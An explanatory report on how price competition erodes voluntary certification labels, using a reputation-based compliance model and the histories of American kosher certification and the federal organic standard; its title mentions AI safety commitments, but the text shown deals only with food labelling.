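# How Competition Weakens Voluntary Certification, from Food Labels to AI Safety Standards

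## What a certification label does and why competition weakens it

In voluntary certification, a firm agrees to meet a published standard and lets an outside body inspect it, and in return may print a label on what it sells. Food companies have used such labels for kosher, organic, free-range and fair trade goods, and many supermarkets ask their suppliers to pass safety audits that work in much the same way. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have also published voluntary safety commitments. A firm that keeps such a promise bears a cost that its rivals can avoid. Whether it continues to keep the promise depends on what it gets in return and how likely it is to lose that by cheating.

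### Goods that buyers cannot judge

A shopper cannot tell by looking at an egg or eating it whether the hen that laid it ever went outdoors. Economists call such an egg a credence good, meaning a product whose relevant quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). According to *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, Darby and Karni added it to an earlier classification by the economist Phillip Nelson, which distinguished goods that buyers inspect before purchase, such as clothes, from goods whose quality they learn in use, such as wine.

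Hidden quality can badly damage a market even when buyers eventually learn the truth. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed this with used cars. Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars below *p* will sell, so the average car for sale has quality *p*/2, and a buyer who knows this will pay at most three-quarters of *p*. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are therefore sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof counted the lost honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the losses of cheated buyers. He named guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification among the institutions that counteract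 the problem.

Brand names work because a disappointed customer can stop buying, but a customer who buys a credence good never finds out that she has reason to be disappointed. McCluskey's *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods* (2000) modelled this case and found that, even with repeat business, the producer uses the cheapest method in every period and a claim to be organic earns nothing extra. She calls an organic label that a producer issues himself, without monitoring, "just cheap talk". As an example of false labelling, she cites the president of Glacial Ridge Foods, a Minnesota wholesaler, who confessed to investigators in 1996 that his firm had been selling ordinary beans and barley as organic.

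If an outside inspector checks even a fraction of producers and publishes the results, buyers can punish those that fail. Honest producers can then charge a premium, the extra price a certified product earns over an uncertified one.

### Who stands behind a carton of eggs

A standard-setter writes the rules behind a free-range seal on a carton of eggs, such as how much outdoor space each hen must have. A certifier sends an inspector to the farm, grants the label, and can withdraw it. An accreditor, often a government agency, may approve and inspect certifiers.

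One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. In *Voluntary environmental and social labels in the food sector*, Liu describes a fair trade network in which one body writes the standard and another, FLO-Cert, checks compliance with it. But he also describes two certifiers, Ecocert and IMO, that developed their own fair trade schemes.

A certifier earns its income from the firms it inspects, not directly from the shoppers who rely on its inspections. The shopper pays the premium to the shop, and some of it reaches the farm. The farm pays the certifier, generally for the inspector's time and travel, as Liu explains. Some schemes add an annual fee. Farms in the Rainforest Alliance scheme, for example, pay one to the network behind its standard, based on the area of land they certify.

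The shopper also doesn't usually know whose inspection she is relying on. Mysliveček (2009) pointed out in *Essays on quality assurance mechanisms* that buyers of organic food typically learn only that some accredited body certified the product. The United States alone had 55 such certifiers when he wrote, too many for shoppers to keep track of. Eggs from a farm with a lax certifier can then sell at the same price as eggs from a farm with a strict one, so Akerlof's used-car problem recurs among certifiers.

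### The compliance condition

A certified farm can keep to the rules or quietly save the money. Let *c* be the yearly cost it saves by cheating, *q* the yearly chance that the certifier catches it, *V* the value today of the future profit it expects from the label, and *F* the fine. Cheating for a year brings in *c* for certain. With probability *q* it also costs the farm the label and the fine. The farm therefore complies when

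*q*(*V* + *F*) ≥ *c*.

The idea comes from economic models of reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court or regulator will enforce its promises. They assumed that one cheated customer tells all the others, and that the cheat never again sells anything customers cannot check before buying. Even under these favourable conditions, a firm stays honest only if the future extra profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. If the price just covers the cost of honest production, there is no extra profit to lose, and every firm cheats. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, similarly found that sellers will cut quality unless high-quality goods sell above their cost. Both models assume that buyers always find out. McCluskey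 replaced that certainty with a probability of accurate monitoring, and her condition for an organic producer to stay honest is, in this report's notation, *qV* ≥ *c*. The fine is a simple addition to her condition.

A small fall in the premium can be enough to upset the balance, as this example with invented numbers shows. All amounts are per dozen eggs of yearly output. Certified eggs sell for $1.00 more than ordinary ones and cost $0.70 more to produce, so an honest farm earns an extra $0.30 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, earning $0.30 a year forever is worth $3.00 today. The certifier has a one-in-four chance of catching a cheat and charges no fine. Rival farms then push the premium down to $0.90.

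| Premium | *q* | *F* | *V* | *q*(*V* + *F*) | Result, with *c* = $0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.25 | none | $3.00 | $0.75 | complies |
| $0.90 | 0.25 | none | $2.00 | $0.50 | cheats |
| $0.90 | 0.35 | none | $2.00 | $0.70 | just complies |
| $0.90 | 0.25 | $0.80 | $2.00 | $0.70 | just complies |

Cutting the premium by a tenth, to $0.90, reduces *V* by a third, because the farm's costs stay the same and the whole cut comes out of its profit. An honest farm still makes $0.20 on every dozen and could stay honest indefinitely, but it does better by cheating. Price competition therefore makes cheating attractive well before honest farms start losing money.

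Without a fine, the yearly profit from the label must be at least the discount rate times *c*, divided by *q*, or $0.28 here. The farm therefore needs a premium of $0.98, two cents less than it receives in the first row of the table. If the certifier caught every cheat within the year, a profit of $0.07 would be enough. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the 1983 article, contains the same relation. There the seller's margin equals the discount rate times the cost saved by cutting quality, and a defect that buyers are slow to notice, or often miss, has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

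Larger fines can make up for fewer inspections, but the fine needed rises steeply as inspections become rarer. At the $0.90 premium, a certifier that caught one cheat in ten would need a fine of $5.00 a dozen. Zambujal-Oliveira, Silva and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Game Theory Analysis of Third-Party Regulation in Organic Supply Chains*, find the same pattern for a producer with no future profit at stake. With organic food priced at 12 and conventional food at 8, the smallest fine that deters fraud is 1 when the chance of inspection is 0.8 and 16 when the chance is 0.2. The direction of this result is more reliable than the figures, because another formula in the same preprint requires an inspection probability of 1.56, and a probability cannot exceed 1. A private certifier may also lack the power to impose fines. McCluskey notes that governments can prosecute, while private monitors must rely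 on bad publicity and civil suits.

### What the condition leaves out

The table assumes that a farm that loses the label earns no profit afterwards, which is roughly right if it goes back to selling ordinary eggs at cost. Klein and Leffler make a similar assumption, that a caught firm cannot start again in the industry under a new name. If the farm can instead move to a less demanding label and make $0.10 a dozen there, expulsion costs it only $0.20 a year, *V* is $2.00 even at the full $1.00 premium, and the farm cheats. A farmer who has paid for fences and hen houses that are useless for ordinary production has more to lose from expulsion, which is why Klein and Leffler treat such unrecoverable investments as a kind of security for good behaviour.

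Two further simplifications matter less for the argument. First, the farm's output is fixed, whereas Klein and Leffler let a cheat expand output while the deception lasts, which increases the gain from cheating. Second, the farmer places no value on honesty for its own sake. Many farmers do, but they sell in the same market as farmers who don't, whose lower costs help to set the price.

In Shapiro's model, free entry does not erode the premium, because a new firm has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until it has proved itself, and that early loss offsets its later margin. A certification label removes most of this early loss. As Mysliveček observes, one organisation's reputation replaces those that producers would otherwise have to build individually. A farm that passes its first inspection can charge the full premium immediately. This helps honest newcomers, but it also means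 that, unless conversion is slow or demand keeps growing, new farms will probably keep joining until the premium is close to the extra cost of production, at which point *V* disappears.

### Four routes to a weaker label

Cheating by certified farms is only one of the things that can follow.

The standard-setter may loosen the rules. Suppose the premium stays at $0.90 and the farms persuade the standard-setter to trim the outdoor requirement until compliance costs $0.64 a dozen instead of $0.70. *V* rises to $2.60, and a one-in-four chance of losing it means an expected loss of $0.65, more than the cost of compliance, so the farms comply again. The certifier finds no more violations than before the premium fell, but the hens have less room and the seal on the carton looks the same. This change, which may be called drift in the rules, never shows up in compliance figures and can even improve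 them.

Drift in the checking means that inspections or penalties weaken while the written requirements stay the same. At the $1.00 premium, a fall in *q* from one in four to one in five is enough to make cheating profitable. Competition can cause this drift through certifier shopping, in which a firm chooses the certifier it expects to be most lenient. It can also reduce the certifier's future profits, which, like a firm's, are a reason to stay honest. Mysliveček cites a 2004 result by the economist Roland Strausz that a high fee keeps a certifier honest, since one that earns little from certifying may do better by taking a bribe. His own model adds that cheap certification combined with imperfect tests can attract producers who do not meet the standard but hope to pass anyway. He does not conclude that there should be only one certifier, because a monopolist would set the fee too high.

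A third possibility is that a cheaper rival label appears while the original keeps its rules and inspections unchanged. Few shoppers will compare the two sets of rules. If they assume the labels are roughly equivalent, the strict label's premium falls towards that of the lax one, and *V* falls too. Expelled farms can also join the rival, which reduces the penalty for cheating further.

Firms may instead leave the program. Farms differ in their costs, and one that spends an extra $0.95 a dozen on free-range production loses money at a premium of $0.90 and goes back to ordinary eggs. This deceives nobody, and the label keeps its meaning on the cartons that still carry it, but there are fewer of those cartons and fewer hens outdoors. The standard-setter also loses the departing farms' fees, and if it depends on fees, it has a reason to relax the rules for the farms that remain.

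A mandatory floor is a legal minimum that binds every firm using a term or selling a product, so a farm can't opt out of it as it can from a voluntary scheme. In Shapiro's 1980 paper, a higher legal minimum also makes the better grades easier to sustain, because a cheat can no longer cut quality so far. Suppose the law requires all egg farms to adopt practices that cost $0.20 a dozen, inspectors enforce it, and the price of ordinary eggs rises by $0.20. If certified eggs stay at the price they had under the $0.90 premium, the premium falls to $0.70 and the saving from cheating falls to $0.50. An honest certified farm still earns its $0.20 and *V* is still $2.00, so a one-in-four chance of losing *V* is now just enough to keep the farm honest, with no extra inspections and no fine. Shapiro also noted that the floor hurts some customers by taking the cheapest products, which they wanted, off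 the market.

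## Kosher and organic certifiers before federal rules, to 1990

Kosher and organic foods are both credence goods. In the twentieth-century United States, both labels earned a premium and attracted cheats, and private certifiers took on the job of catching them. The large kosher certifiers became reliable without a federal rule, while competing fiercely with one another. Organic growers asked Congress for a federal rule after less than twenty years of private certification.

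### Kosher meat in New York

At the start of the twentieth century, the American kosher meat trade was notorious for price-fixing, racketeering and even murder, as the legal scholar Timothy Lytton recounts in *Kosher* (2013). His later article, *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014), reports that in 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. Trade associations and consumer advocates put the share at 50% to 65%.

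Genuine kosher meat was expensive because it needed a specially trained slaughterer, a rabbi on site, and supervision from slaughter until sale. A butcher who sold ordinary meat as kosher avoided these costs and still collected the premium, or could use part of the saving to undercut honest competitors. In the compliance condition of the previous section, *c* was large and *q*, the chance of getting caught, was tiny. By the late 1930s the city had 18,000 kosher food establishments, but it employed only six full-time kosher inspectors and the state ten. Even if all sixteen had worked only in the city, each would have had more than 1,100 businesses to watch.

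In the Old World, Jewish community councils had legal power to decide who could slaughter and sell kosher meat. American rabbis had no such power, and most communities had several rival synagogues, so anyone who disliked a ruling could join another congregation or found one. Many rabbis also certified food to supplement a meagre salary, and the companies whose food they judged paid them directly. According to *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*, in the Jewish Review of Books, packages often carried only a plain letter K, and in many cases no rabbi stood behind it. Even when one did, shoppers didn't know who he was, so he had little to gain from being strict.

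### A symbol with an owner

The Orthodox Union (OU), an association of synagogues, changed this arrangement for packaged food. Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who took over its certification service in 1950, built its symbol into a brand. Food companies paid the OU's central office, which paid its rabbis a fixed salary, so a rabbi no longer lost income by rejecting a product. The OU itself still depended on its clients' fees.

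Unlike a plain K, the OU's symbol showed shoppers which agency was responsible if they found a forbidden ingredient, so they could avoid everything else that agency had approved. Competitors copied the model with their own symbols and began to train inspectors in food chemistry as well as Jewish law. They also kept decisions about kosher standards separate from the work of finding new clients.

Packaged food was easier to police than meat. A cake-mix factory needs an initial inspection and then visits anywhere from weekly to yearly, and the company can spread the cost over tens or hundreds of thousands of boxes. Cheating saves very little per box. The label could also raise sales. Rosenberg told food executives that kosher buyers, though few, lived mainly in the big-city markets, where their purchases could win a product better shelf space and so more sales to everyone else. One marketing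 manager at Duncan Hines recalled that cake-mix sales to ordinary shoppers rose 40% within two months of certification. Many other companies evidently saw value in the label too, since the OU went from certifying 184 products for 37 companies in 1945 to more than 2,500 for 475 companies in 1970.

Lytton names the lower unit cost as one reason fraud declined. Part of the improvement since 1925 therefore came from a change in what kosher shoppers bought, and would probably have happened under less careful certifiers too.

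### Agencies that rely on one another's work

An ice-cream maker who wants a kosher symbol must use kosher vanilla extract. If one agency certifies the extract and another the ice cream, a mistake by the first makes the second agency's symbol false as well. The second agency therefore has a reason to check the first agency's work, and the first has a reason to meet the second's standards, since otherwise its client will lose customers. The large agencies all certify both ingredients and finished products, so they all check one another. Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification a Model for Improving Private Food Safety Audits* (2013) presents this scrutiny as one of the main protections against corner-cutting. It makes certifier shopping risky, because an ingredient maker that picks a lenient agency may be unable to sell to clients of stricter ones.

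In 1986 the kosher certification agency Star-K discovered another agency's mistake. A few days before Passover, a Star-K rabbi noticed jars of chopped herring in the Passover section of a Maryland supermarket. A rival agency, Kof-K, had certified the herring as kosher but not as kosher for Passover, and he wondered what the vinegar contained. He traced it from the herring company to a vinegar supplier and then to a French alcohol manufacturer, Sofecia, which told him that it made the alcohol from grapes. Jewish law treats such alcohol as a form of wine, which is kosher only if Jews alone have produced it. A third agency, OK, had certified the alcohol by mistake.

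Star-K, Kof-K and the OU published alerts, banned OK-certified vinegar from their clients' products, and ordered recalls. Nobody could tell which batches contained the alcohol, so companies threw away suspect pickles, ketchup and mustard worth millions of dollars.

The rival agencies had a motive to act and could refuse the vinegar. But they had also relied on OK's approval without checking it themselves. OK's director replied that vinegar companies under the other agencies' supervision had bought alcohol from Sofecia since 1980, when no one supervised it. If he was right, the industry missed the problem for about six years before someone found it by chance while looking at a jar of herring.

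The repairs depended more on cooperation than on rivalry. A year earlier, the agencies had founded the Association of Kashrus Organizations (*kashrus* is the Hebrew term for the dietary rules). After the scandal, it set up a system for warning members quickly about certification problems and drew up guidelines to deter agencies from soliciting one another's clients. Its meetings also helped produce shared standards. The association can't enforce any of this, but the industry is concentrated enough for informal pressure to matter. The United States has more than 300 kosher certifiers, but the five largest control over 80% of the market. These large agencies do compete, but their managers know one another and have agreed to limit some forms of competition. Lytton acknowledges that such concentration also carries a risk of collusion.

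### Buyers who check

Scrutiny by other agencies protects ingredients such as vanilla better than finished products such as ice cream, which go straight to shoppers. For finished products, the agencies answer to a small group of demanding customers. More than twelve million Americans buy kosher food because it is kosher, but only 8% of them, just under a million people, are religious Jews. The rest buy it for reasons such as health, taste or lactose intolerance. The observant minority reads ingredient lists, phones an agency's hotline when a supposedly dairy-free product lists milk, and warns friends. Agencies set their standards largely to satisfy these customers, and the other eleven million buyers benefit from the observant minority's vigilance.

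Insurers can also play the role of the watchful buyer. Lytton's second example of reliable private certification is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested electrical goods and building materials since the 1890s. Fire insurers made coverage conditional on the use of materials UL had approved, and they investigated fires for signs that UL had certified a product wrongly.

Kosher agencies also have a motive that the compliance condition leaves out. Many of their staff believe that causing another Jew to eat forbidden food is a grievous sin, and many of their managers are also rabbis or teachers in the communities that eat the food they certify.

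### How good the evidence is

The OU certifies about half a million products a year. Its legal department investigates around 500 cases of questionable use of the symbol and takes action in about 50, or one for every 10,000 products. These figures come from the OU itself and include only problems that someone noticed. Lytton finds them credible because the agencies regularly publish their mistakes, even though doing so somewhat hurts them and their clients. New York State provides a partial outside check. Between 2005 and 2010 its inspectors visited nearly 900 industrial kosher plants more than 3,700 times, found four violations of the state's kosher fraud law, and issued sixteen warnings. In 2011 budget cuts removed ten of the eleven inspectors.

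Lytton does not claim that this is conclusive. The 1925 estimates concerned meat, and the modern figures mostly concern factories, so they measure different things. Compliance figures also don't show whether the rules themselves have drifted. Rabbis disagree about what the kosher standard should be. Some critics accuse the OU of cutting corners, and others accuse it of charging to certify products that don't need it. Most agencies follow common standards, but some apply more lenient ones for buyers outside the religious mainstream.

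### What "organic" meant before 1990

Farmers began marketing organic food in the 1940s, but hardly anyone verified their claims until the 1970s. In 1973 growers founded California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF) to define "organic" and stop fraud. CCOF wrote a standard, certified farms against it, and served as the growers' trade association. Oregon enacted the first legal definition of organic food at about the same time. By the start of 1991, 22 states had organic laws or regulations, and more than 30 government and private groups certified farms and food, according to Lynch's *Congress Mandates National Organic Food Standards*. Some private certifiers, such as Oregon Tilth, worked in several states.

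Lynch, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, describes the various organic rules as very similar, while Bones (1992), in *State and Federal Organic Food Certification Laws*, calls the state definitions inconsistent and conflicting. The rules generally excluded most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers but differed on details that cost farmers money.

The Texas agriculture department, which certified farms from 1988, required a three-year crop rotation plan for each field, water supply tests, and a 25-foot buffer between organic land and a neighbour's conventional land. It let farmers converting their land use a synthetic material once to start rebuilding the soil. California's 1990 law relied mainly on lists of permitted and prohibited materials. It allowed contaminated water if the farm was not the source of the contamination, and until 1995 it required only twelve months without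 prohibited materials before planting. For organic milk, New Hampshire required that cows eat only organic feed, while Kansas and Maine required unmedicated feed. Processed food with the word "organic" on the label contained between 40% and 100% organic ingredients.

Farmers in Texas and California could sell food as organic without a certificate, but they sought one because a certifier's seal helped them in the market.

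Sales of organic food grew from $174 million in 1980 to $1.25 billion in 1989. More food crossed state lines, and distant buyers found a farm's claims harder and more expensive to verify. Lynch observes that the price premium and the potential for fraud also rose. The Food and Drug Administration could investigate deliberate mislabelling, but without a legal definition of "organic" it had to treat each case separately.

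### The carrot case

In the spring of 1988, an employee of Albert's Organics, a Los Angeles produce broker, visited a much smaller company, Pacific Organics, unannounced because some of its carrots had looked too perfect to be organic. She said she found discarded bags from a grower who did not farm organically, and that workers appeared to be repacking his carrots as organic. She called her employer and CCOF, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Dubious Roots*. Shops along the West Coast took carrots off their shelves, and in June the state sent Pacific Organics a notice of violation. The owner denied the charges, according to a second report, *State Officials Say Produce Distributor Violated Law*.

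California had regulated organic labels since the beginning of the decade, but the law had no enforcement procedure, CCOF's former director recalled in New Hope Network's *From the organic history book*. Publicity took the place of enforcement. The packer went out of business, and the case led to calls for criminal penalties, he told Modern Farmer.

A competitor's employee exposed the carrots, much as a rival agency's rabbi had traced the vinegar two years earlier. But the kosher agencies could then keep the vinegar out of their clients' factories, and CCOF had no comparable power. It owned its seal but not the word "organic", which, like the letter K, belonged to no one. CCOF had no power over a packer who had never joined, and a farmer it expelled for cheating could go on selling food as organic without the seal. That same option reduced *V* in the egg example.

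Organic shoppers also paid less attention to certifiers. In a 1989 survey of California shoppers that Lynch cites, three-quarters said that organic certification was very important to them, but only about 20% mentioned private certification seals when asked how they checked that food was organic. More than half relied on labels or shop displays, and over 40% on the seller's reputation. Nearly half wrongly believed that organic meant free of residues. British certifiers later had the same difficulty. The Soil Association set stricter poultry rules than European law required and hoped that shoppers would notice. Wright, a food consultant and former member of the association's council, calls that hope naive and unsuccessful in *Beyond the Boy Scout's sleeve*.

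Mutual checking was also weaker among organic certifiers than among kosher ones. A carrot usually goes from farm to shop without becoming an ingredient in something that another certifier must approve. Processed organic food made certifiers depend on one another more, but standards varied from state to state, so they had no common test for accepting one another's ingredients. There were also many organic certifiers, and no small group of them led the industry as the large kosher agencies did. Organic certifiers did share a sense of mission, which CCOF showed when it took a considerable risk by publicly pursuing the carrot case while the organic market was still small.

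Neither Bones nor Lynch describes a certifier that loosened its rules to attract farms. The more basic weakness before 1990 was that sellers could use the word "organic" without going to a certifier at all.

### The 1990 Act

Lynch says that Congress acted at the organic industry's request. According to Bones, however, mainstream produce groups, including the United Fresh Fruit and Vegetable Association, may have pushed hardest for federal rules, partly to secure a market niche for their members. CCOF and other organic associations then took the initiative to keep their influence over the result. They also had commercial reasons to act. Farmers who wanted to sell in other states lacked a single set of rules, and a Senate report found that many large distributors and retailers refused to buy a wide range of organic products because they doubted the labels.

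California tightened its own law first, with the California Organic Foods Act of 1990. CCOF worked on the act with state legislator Sam Farr, and the act's standards later became a basis for the federal programme, according to UC Santa Cruz (2012). The act introduced civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation and compulsory registration for organic producers, whose fees paid for enforcement.

Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced the main Senate bill, and Representative Peter DeFazio of Oregon won narrow approval for a more moderate House version in August 1990. According to Texas A&M's *Organic Certification*, negotiators from the two chambers agreed on 5 October to accept the House's organic provisions. They left out the Senate's stated aim of encouraging environmental stewardship, which helped avoid objections from other interest groups. The president signed the Organic Foods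 Production Act of 1990 on 28 November as part of that year's farm bill. The Act's three stated purposes are to set national standards for organic products, assure consumers that those products meet a consistent standard, and make interstate trade easier.

The Act set mandatory minimum standards for using the word "organic". From October 1993, farms and food processors would generally need a certificate to use it, although those selling less than $5,000 of produce a year would be exempt. Land had to go three years without prohibited materials before its first organic harvest. A processed food needed at least 95% organic ingredients by weight, excluding water and salt, to be called organic on the front of the package.

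A fifteen-member National Organic Standards Board would advise on the rules. Congress reserved four seats for farmers, two for food handlers, one for a retailer, three for environmental experts, three for consumer or public interest groups, one for a scientist and one for a certifier. The Board would propose a National List of exceptions to the principle that organic producers may use natural substances but not synthetic ones. The Secretary of Agriculture could exempt a synthetic substance only if the Board had recommended it, a limit that became important in later disputes over the rules.

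Private and state certifiers kept their role, but each now needed accreditation from the Secretary. They could not hold a financial interest in their clients, sell them advice or accept gifts, and a private certifier that broke the law could lose its accreditation for three years or more. Anyone who knowingly misused the organic label faced a penalty of up to $10,000, and a farmer who made false statements could lose eligibility for certification for five years. In the compliance condition, the Act added a fine and raised *V*, because a farmer who lost certification could no longer sell food as organic.

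The 1990 federal law did not recreate the competition by reputation that had helped the kosher agencies. A state could impose stricter rules on its own farms, but it could not keep out organic food from other states that met the federal standard, and on Bones's reading state labels could not claim to be superior. Certifiers would still compete for farmers' fees, but shoppers would have even less reason to notice which one had inspected the farm. Much would depend on how well the Department of Agriculture supervised the certifiers. Lynch put the federal cost of the programme at about $31 million a year. In November 1991 Congress provided $120,000 for the National Organic Standards Board and nothing for the rest of the programme. At the end of that year, seven months after the legal deadline, the Secretary of Agriculture had still not appointed the Board's members.

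## The American organic rule and the disputes over its content, 1990 to 2026

The federal rule implementing the 1990 Act took effect in October 2002, nine years after the date Congress had set. From then on, a certifier could not attract farms with an easier standard or hold them to a stricter one. A company that wanted to produce organic food more cheaply without breaking the rule had to get it changed or find a looser reading of its wording.

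### The 1997 draft

The Department of Agriculture's first full draft of the rule, in 1997, did not rule out genetically engineered crops, irradiated food or sewage sludge used as fertiliser. Each could save some producers money, for example because sludge is cheap and irradiated food keeps longer. If a private certifier had allowed these methods, growers who objected could have joined another, but under a single national standard they would have had to share the "organic" label with farms that used them.

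According to Morath's *Regulating Organic*, the National Organic Standards Board objected to all three methods. The department gave way and prohibited them in its final rule, published in December 2000, which the organic community widely accepted.

### One rule for every certifier

The final rule lets a company print the department's seal on any food that meets the Act's 95% threshold for the word "organic". Food below that threshold but with at least 70% organic ingredients may be labeled "made with organic oats", for example, but cannot carry the seal. The department described the rule as a standard for process, not product, so an inspector looks mainly at how a farm works.

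Arthur Harvey, who grew organic blueberries in Maine and inspected farms for accredited certifiers, challenged the requirement that all certifiers apply the same standards. In *Harvey v. Veneman*, a federal appeals court rejected that challenge and also upheld a ban on certifiers advising their clients, even for free, on how to overcome obstacles to certification (Schwarzer, 2005). The Act had barred only paid advice, but the department feared that a certifier might hesitate to report a violation caused by its own mistaken advice.

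Certifiers still compete to some extent, because farms can choose among nearly eighty of them and parts of the rule are open to interpretation. Morath cites a 2018 report in which the Cornucopia Institute, a group that campaigns for small organic farms, claimed that many of the largest certifiers had adopted the most liberal interpretations. If the claim is right, certifier shopping continued on a smaller scale, though the institute is at odds with those certifiers' biggest clients.

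### Synthetic ingredients and the Harvey case

Harvey's larger complaint was that the rule was laxer than the Act. He sued without a lawyer in October 2002, just as the rule took effect, and lost on all nine claims in the district court. Consumer, farm and environmental groups supported his appeal. The appeals court agreed that he could sue as a shopper, because a weaker rule lowers the quality of the food he buys as organic. When a private label loosens its rules, buyers can usually only stop buying the product.

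In January 2005 the court struck down two parts of the rule. One let processors use 38 synthetic substances in food labelled organic. The trade magazine Supermarket News gave baking powder as an example. But the Act said processors could not "add any synthetic ingredient". It allowed some synthetics in growing crops, but in processing its only exceptions were for nonsynthetic substances.

The other part concerned dairy farms converting to organic production. Under the Act, cows needed organic feed for the twelve months before a farm sold their milk as organic. The rule let a farm converting a whole herd use feed that was only 80% organic for the first nine months. If cows eat about the same amount each month, conventional feed could make up 15% of the year's total. Looser rules do not always favour the largest producers. The department justified this one by calling a full year of organic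 feed an "insurmountable economic barrier" for small and medium-sized farms, as quoted in Vina (2005), *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program*.

The court also narrowed an exemption for non-organic farm ingredients that processors cannot buy in organic form, limiting it to ingredients on the Act's National List of exceptions. The rule named five, including cornstarch and pectin, but Harvey feared that each certifier could decide for itself that some other ingredient was unavailable. The department had once read the provision that way. Under that reading, processors would have had a reason to look for the certifier most willing to agree that an ingredient was unavailable.

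Americans bought $13.8 billion of organic food in 2005, according to *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program* (Fiser, 2007). Critics of the ruling claimed it would remove the organic label from up to 90% of processed organic products. In a published reply, Harvey (2005) doubted that so many products relied on synthetics with no natural substitute. If they did, he wrote, the public was being fooled on a grand scale. Beyond Pesticides (2005), a campaign group that backed him in court, claimed that an overwhelming majority of organic shoppers did not think organic food contained synthetic ingredients.

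The department had until June 2006 to write new rules and until June 2007 to begin enforcing them, but Congress acted first, in an annual spending act in November 2005. The act limited the ban on synthetic ingredients to those "not appearing on the National List" and deleted the clause that had kept synthetics used in processing off that list. It also let dairy cows in their conversion year eat crops from land on their own farm that was in its third year of organic management and did not yet fully qualify. It authorised the Secretary of Agriculture to create an emergency procedure for listing, for up to twelve months at a time, farm ingredients that were unavailable in organic form.

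Harvey went back to court, arguing that the new wording covered ingredients, which stay in the food, but not processing aids, which manufacturers remove or leave only in traces. Congress had left no legislative history, the usual record of lawmakers' reasons, but Selya (2007), in *Harvey v. Johanns*, held that it had plainly meant to rescue the department's rule and called Harvey's argument "too clever by half." The Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses, supported the department, as did dairy and fresh produce associations.

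The amendment weakened the standard set by the 1990 Act, while packages still said "organic." It changed little in practice because processors already used the listed synthetics widely. Whether the rules drifted therefore depends on whether the starting point is the Act or industry practice. The Board's veto over new exemptions for synthetics remained as a safeguard.

### Grass for dairy cows

In 2010 the department tightened the original rule, which had required outdoor access for livestock only in general terms. The new pasture rule requires cattle to graze throughout the local grazing season, which must last at least 120 days a year. During the season they must get an average of at least 30% of their feed, measured as dry matter, from grazing. With a 120-day season, a cow that ate the same amount every day would need to get only about 10% of her yearly feed from pasture.

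The Cornucopia Institute calls these requirements a low bar, but they gave inspectors numbers to check, so a farm with thousands of cows and little grass could now clearly fail.

Checks on compliance remained controversial. In 2017 the Washington Post reported that Aurora Organic Dairy, which supplies milk to Walmart and Costco, kept more than 90% of its cows indoors. Morath reports that the department closed its investigation the same year without finding a violation.

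The pasture rule also did not stop large farms from taking over much of the organic milk market. Texas's six organic dairies produce considerably more milk than Wisconsin's roughly 450. In 2021, citing rising costs, the food company Danone said its Horizon Organic brand would end contracts with 89 small dairies in the Northeast. Senators from the region objected, and Danone temporarily extended some contracts. Danone had broken no organic rule, and milk from larger western farms could carry the same seal.

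A separate rule lets a farm convert a conventional dairy herd to organic over one year. After that, the farm must manage its dairy animals organically from the last third of gestation. This prevents the farm from repeatedly raising calves on cheaper conventional feed and converting them just before they begin to give milk.

### Crops without soil

Hydroponic growers raise plants in water with dissolved nutrients, often indoors. Many organic farmers consider soil care central to organic farming, and they found support in the law. The Act requires a farm's organic plan to foster soil fertility, and the federal rule defines organic production partly by the cycling of resources and the conservation of biodiversity. Hydroponic growers replied that they followed the rule's limits on pesticides and met its other requirements. Their method also uses less space, so they can grow food close to the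 people who eat it.

If the department banned soil-less methods, growers who used them would lose the organic premium, but if it allowed them, soil farmers would face cheaper competition under the same seal. Swanton Berry Farm later complained in court that hydroponic strawberries labelled organic sold at prices it could not match. Many soil farmers believe that Driscoll's, the world's largest berry company, grows berries hydroponically. Driscoll's, which has 64% of the American organic berry market by one estimate that Morath cites, denies this but acknowledges growing plants in containers.

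In 2017 the National Organic Standards Board voted to let hydroponic produce keep the organic label. The vote was advisory, but the Department of Agriculture took the same position. In 2019 the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, petitioned the department to ban organic certification of hydroponic produce. The department refused, and the following year the Center and several farms sued. A federal court in California ruled for the department in March 2021, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September 2022.

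Harvey had won his first appeal because the Act expressly banned synthetic ingredients in processing, but the soil farmers had no equally clear sentence to rely on. Hydroponic growers therefore needed only a permissive reading of provisions that most people had assumed were about fields, without Congress amending the Act or the department rewriting its rule. Canadian law, by contrast, does not allow growers to label hydroponic produce as organic.

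### Competition among farms that comply

Scholars use "conventionalisation" for the claim that organic farming has come to resemble the large-scale, specialised farming that its founders rejected. Much of the debate goes back to *From Farm to Table*, a 1997 study of the organic vegetable trade in northern California by Daniel Buck, Christina Getz and Julie Guthman. Guthman returned to the subject in her 2004 book *Agrarian Dreams*.

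The agricultural economist John Ikerd, whom Morath quotes, gives a reason to expect this under a federal rule. Once the law reduces organic farming to a specified production process, a company can run that process as efficiently as a factory. Large producers also benefit most from national standards, because they sell to many distant customers through long supply chains.

These farms don't need to cheat. Suppose a berry grower spends money building up her soil beyond what the rule requires. Rivals who skip this work push down the price of organic berries until she can no longer afford it, so she stops and keeps her certificate. In the compliance condition, her chance of getting caught is zero, because inspectors don't look for practices that the rule doesn't require.

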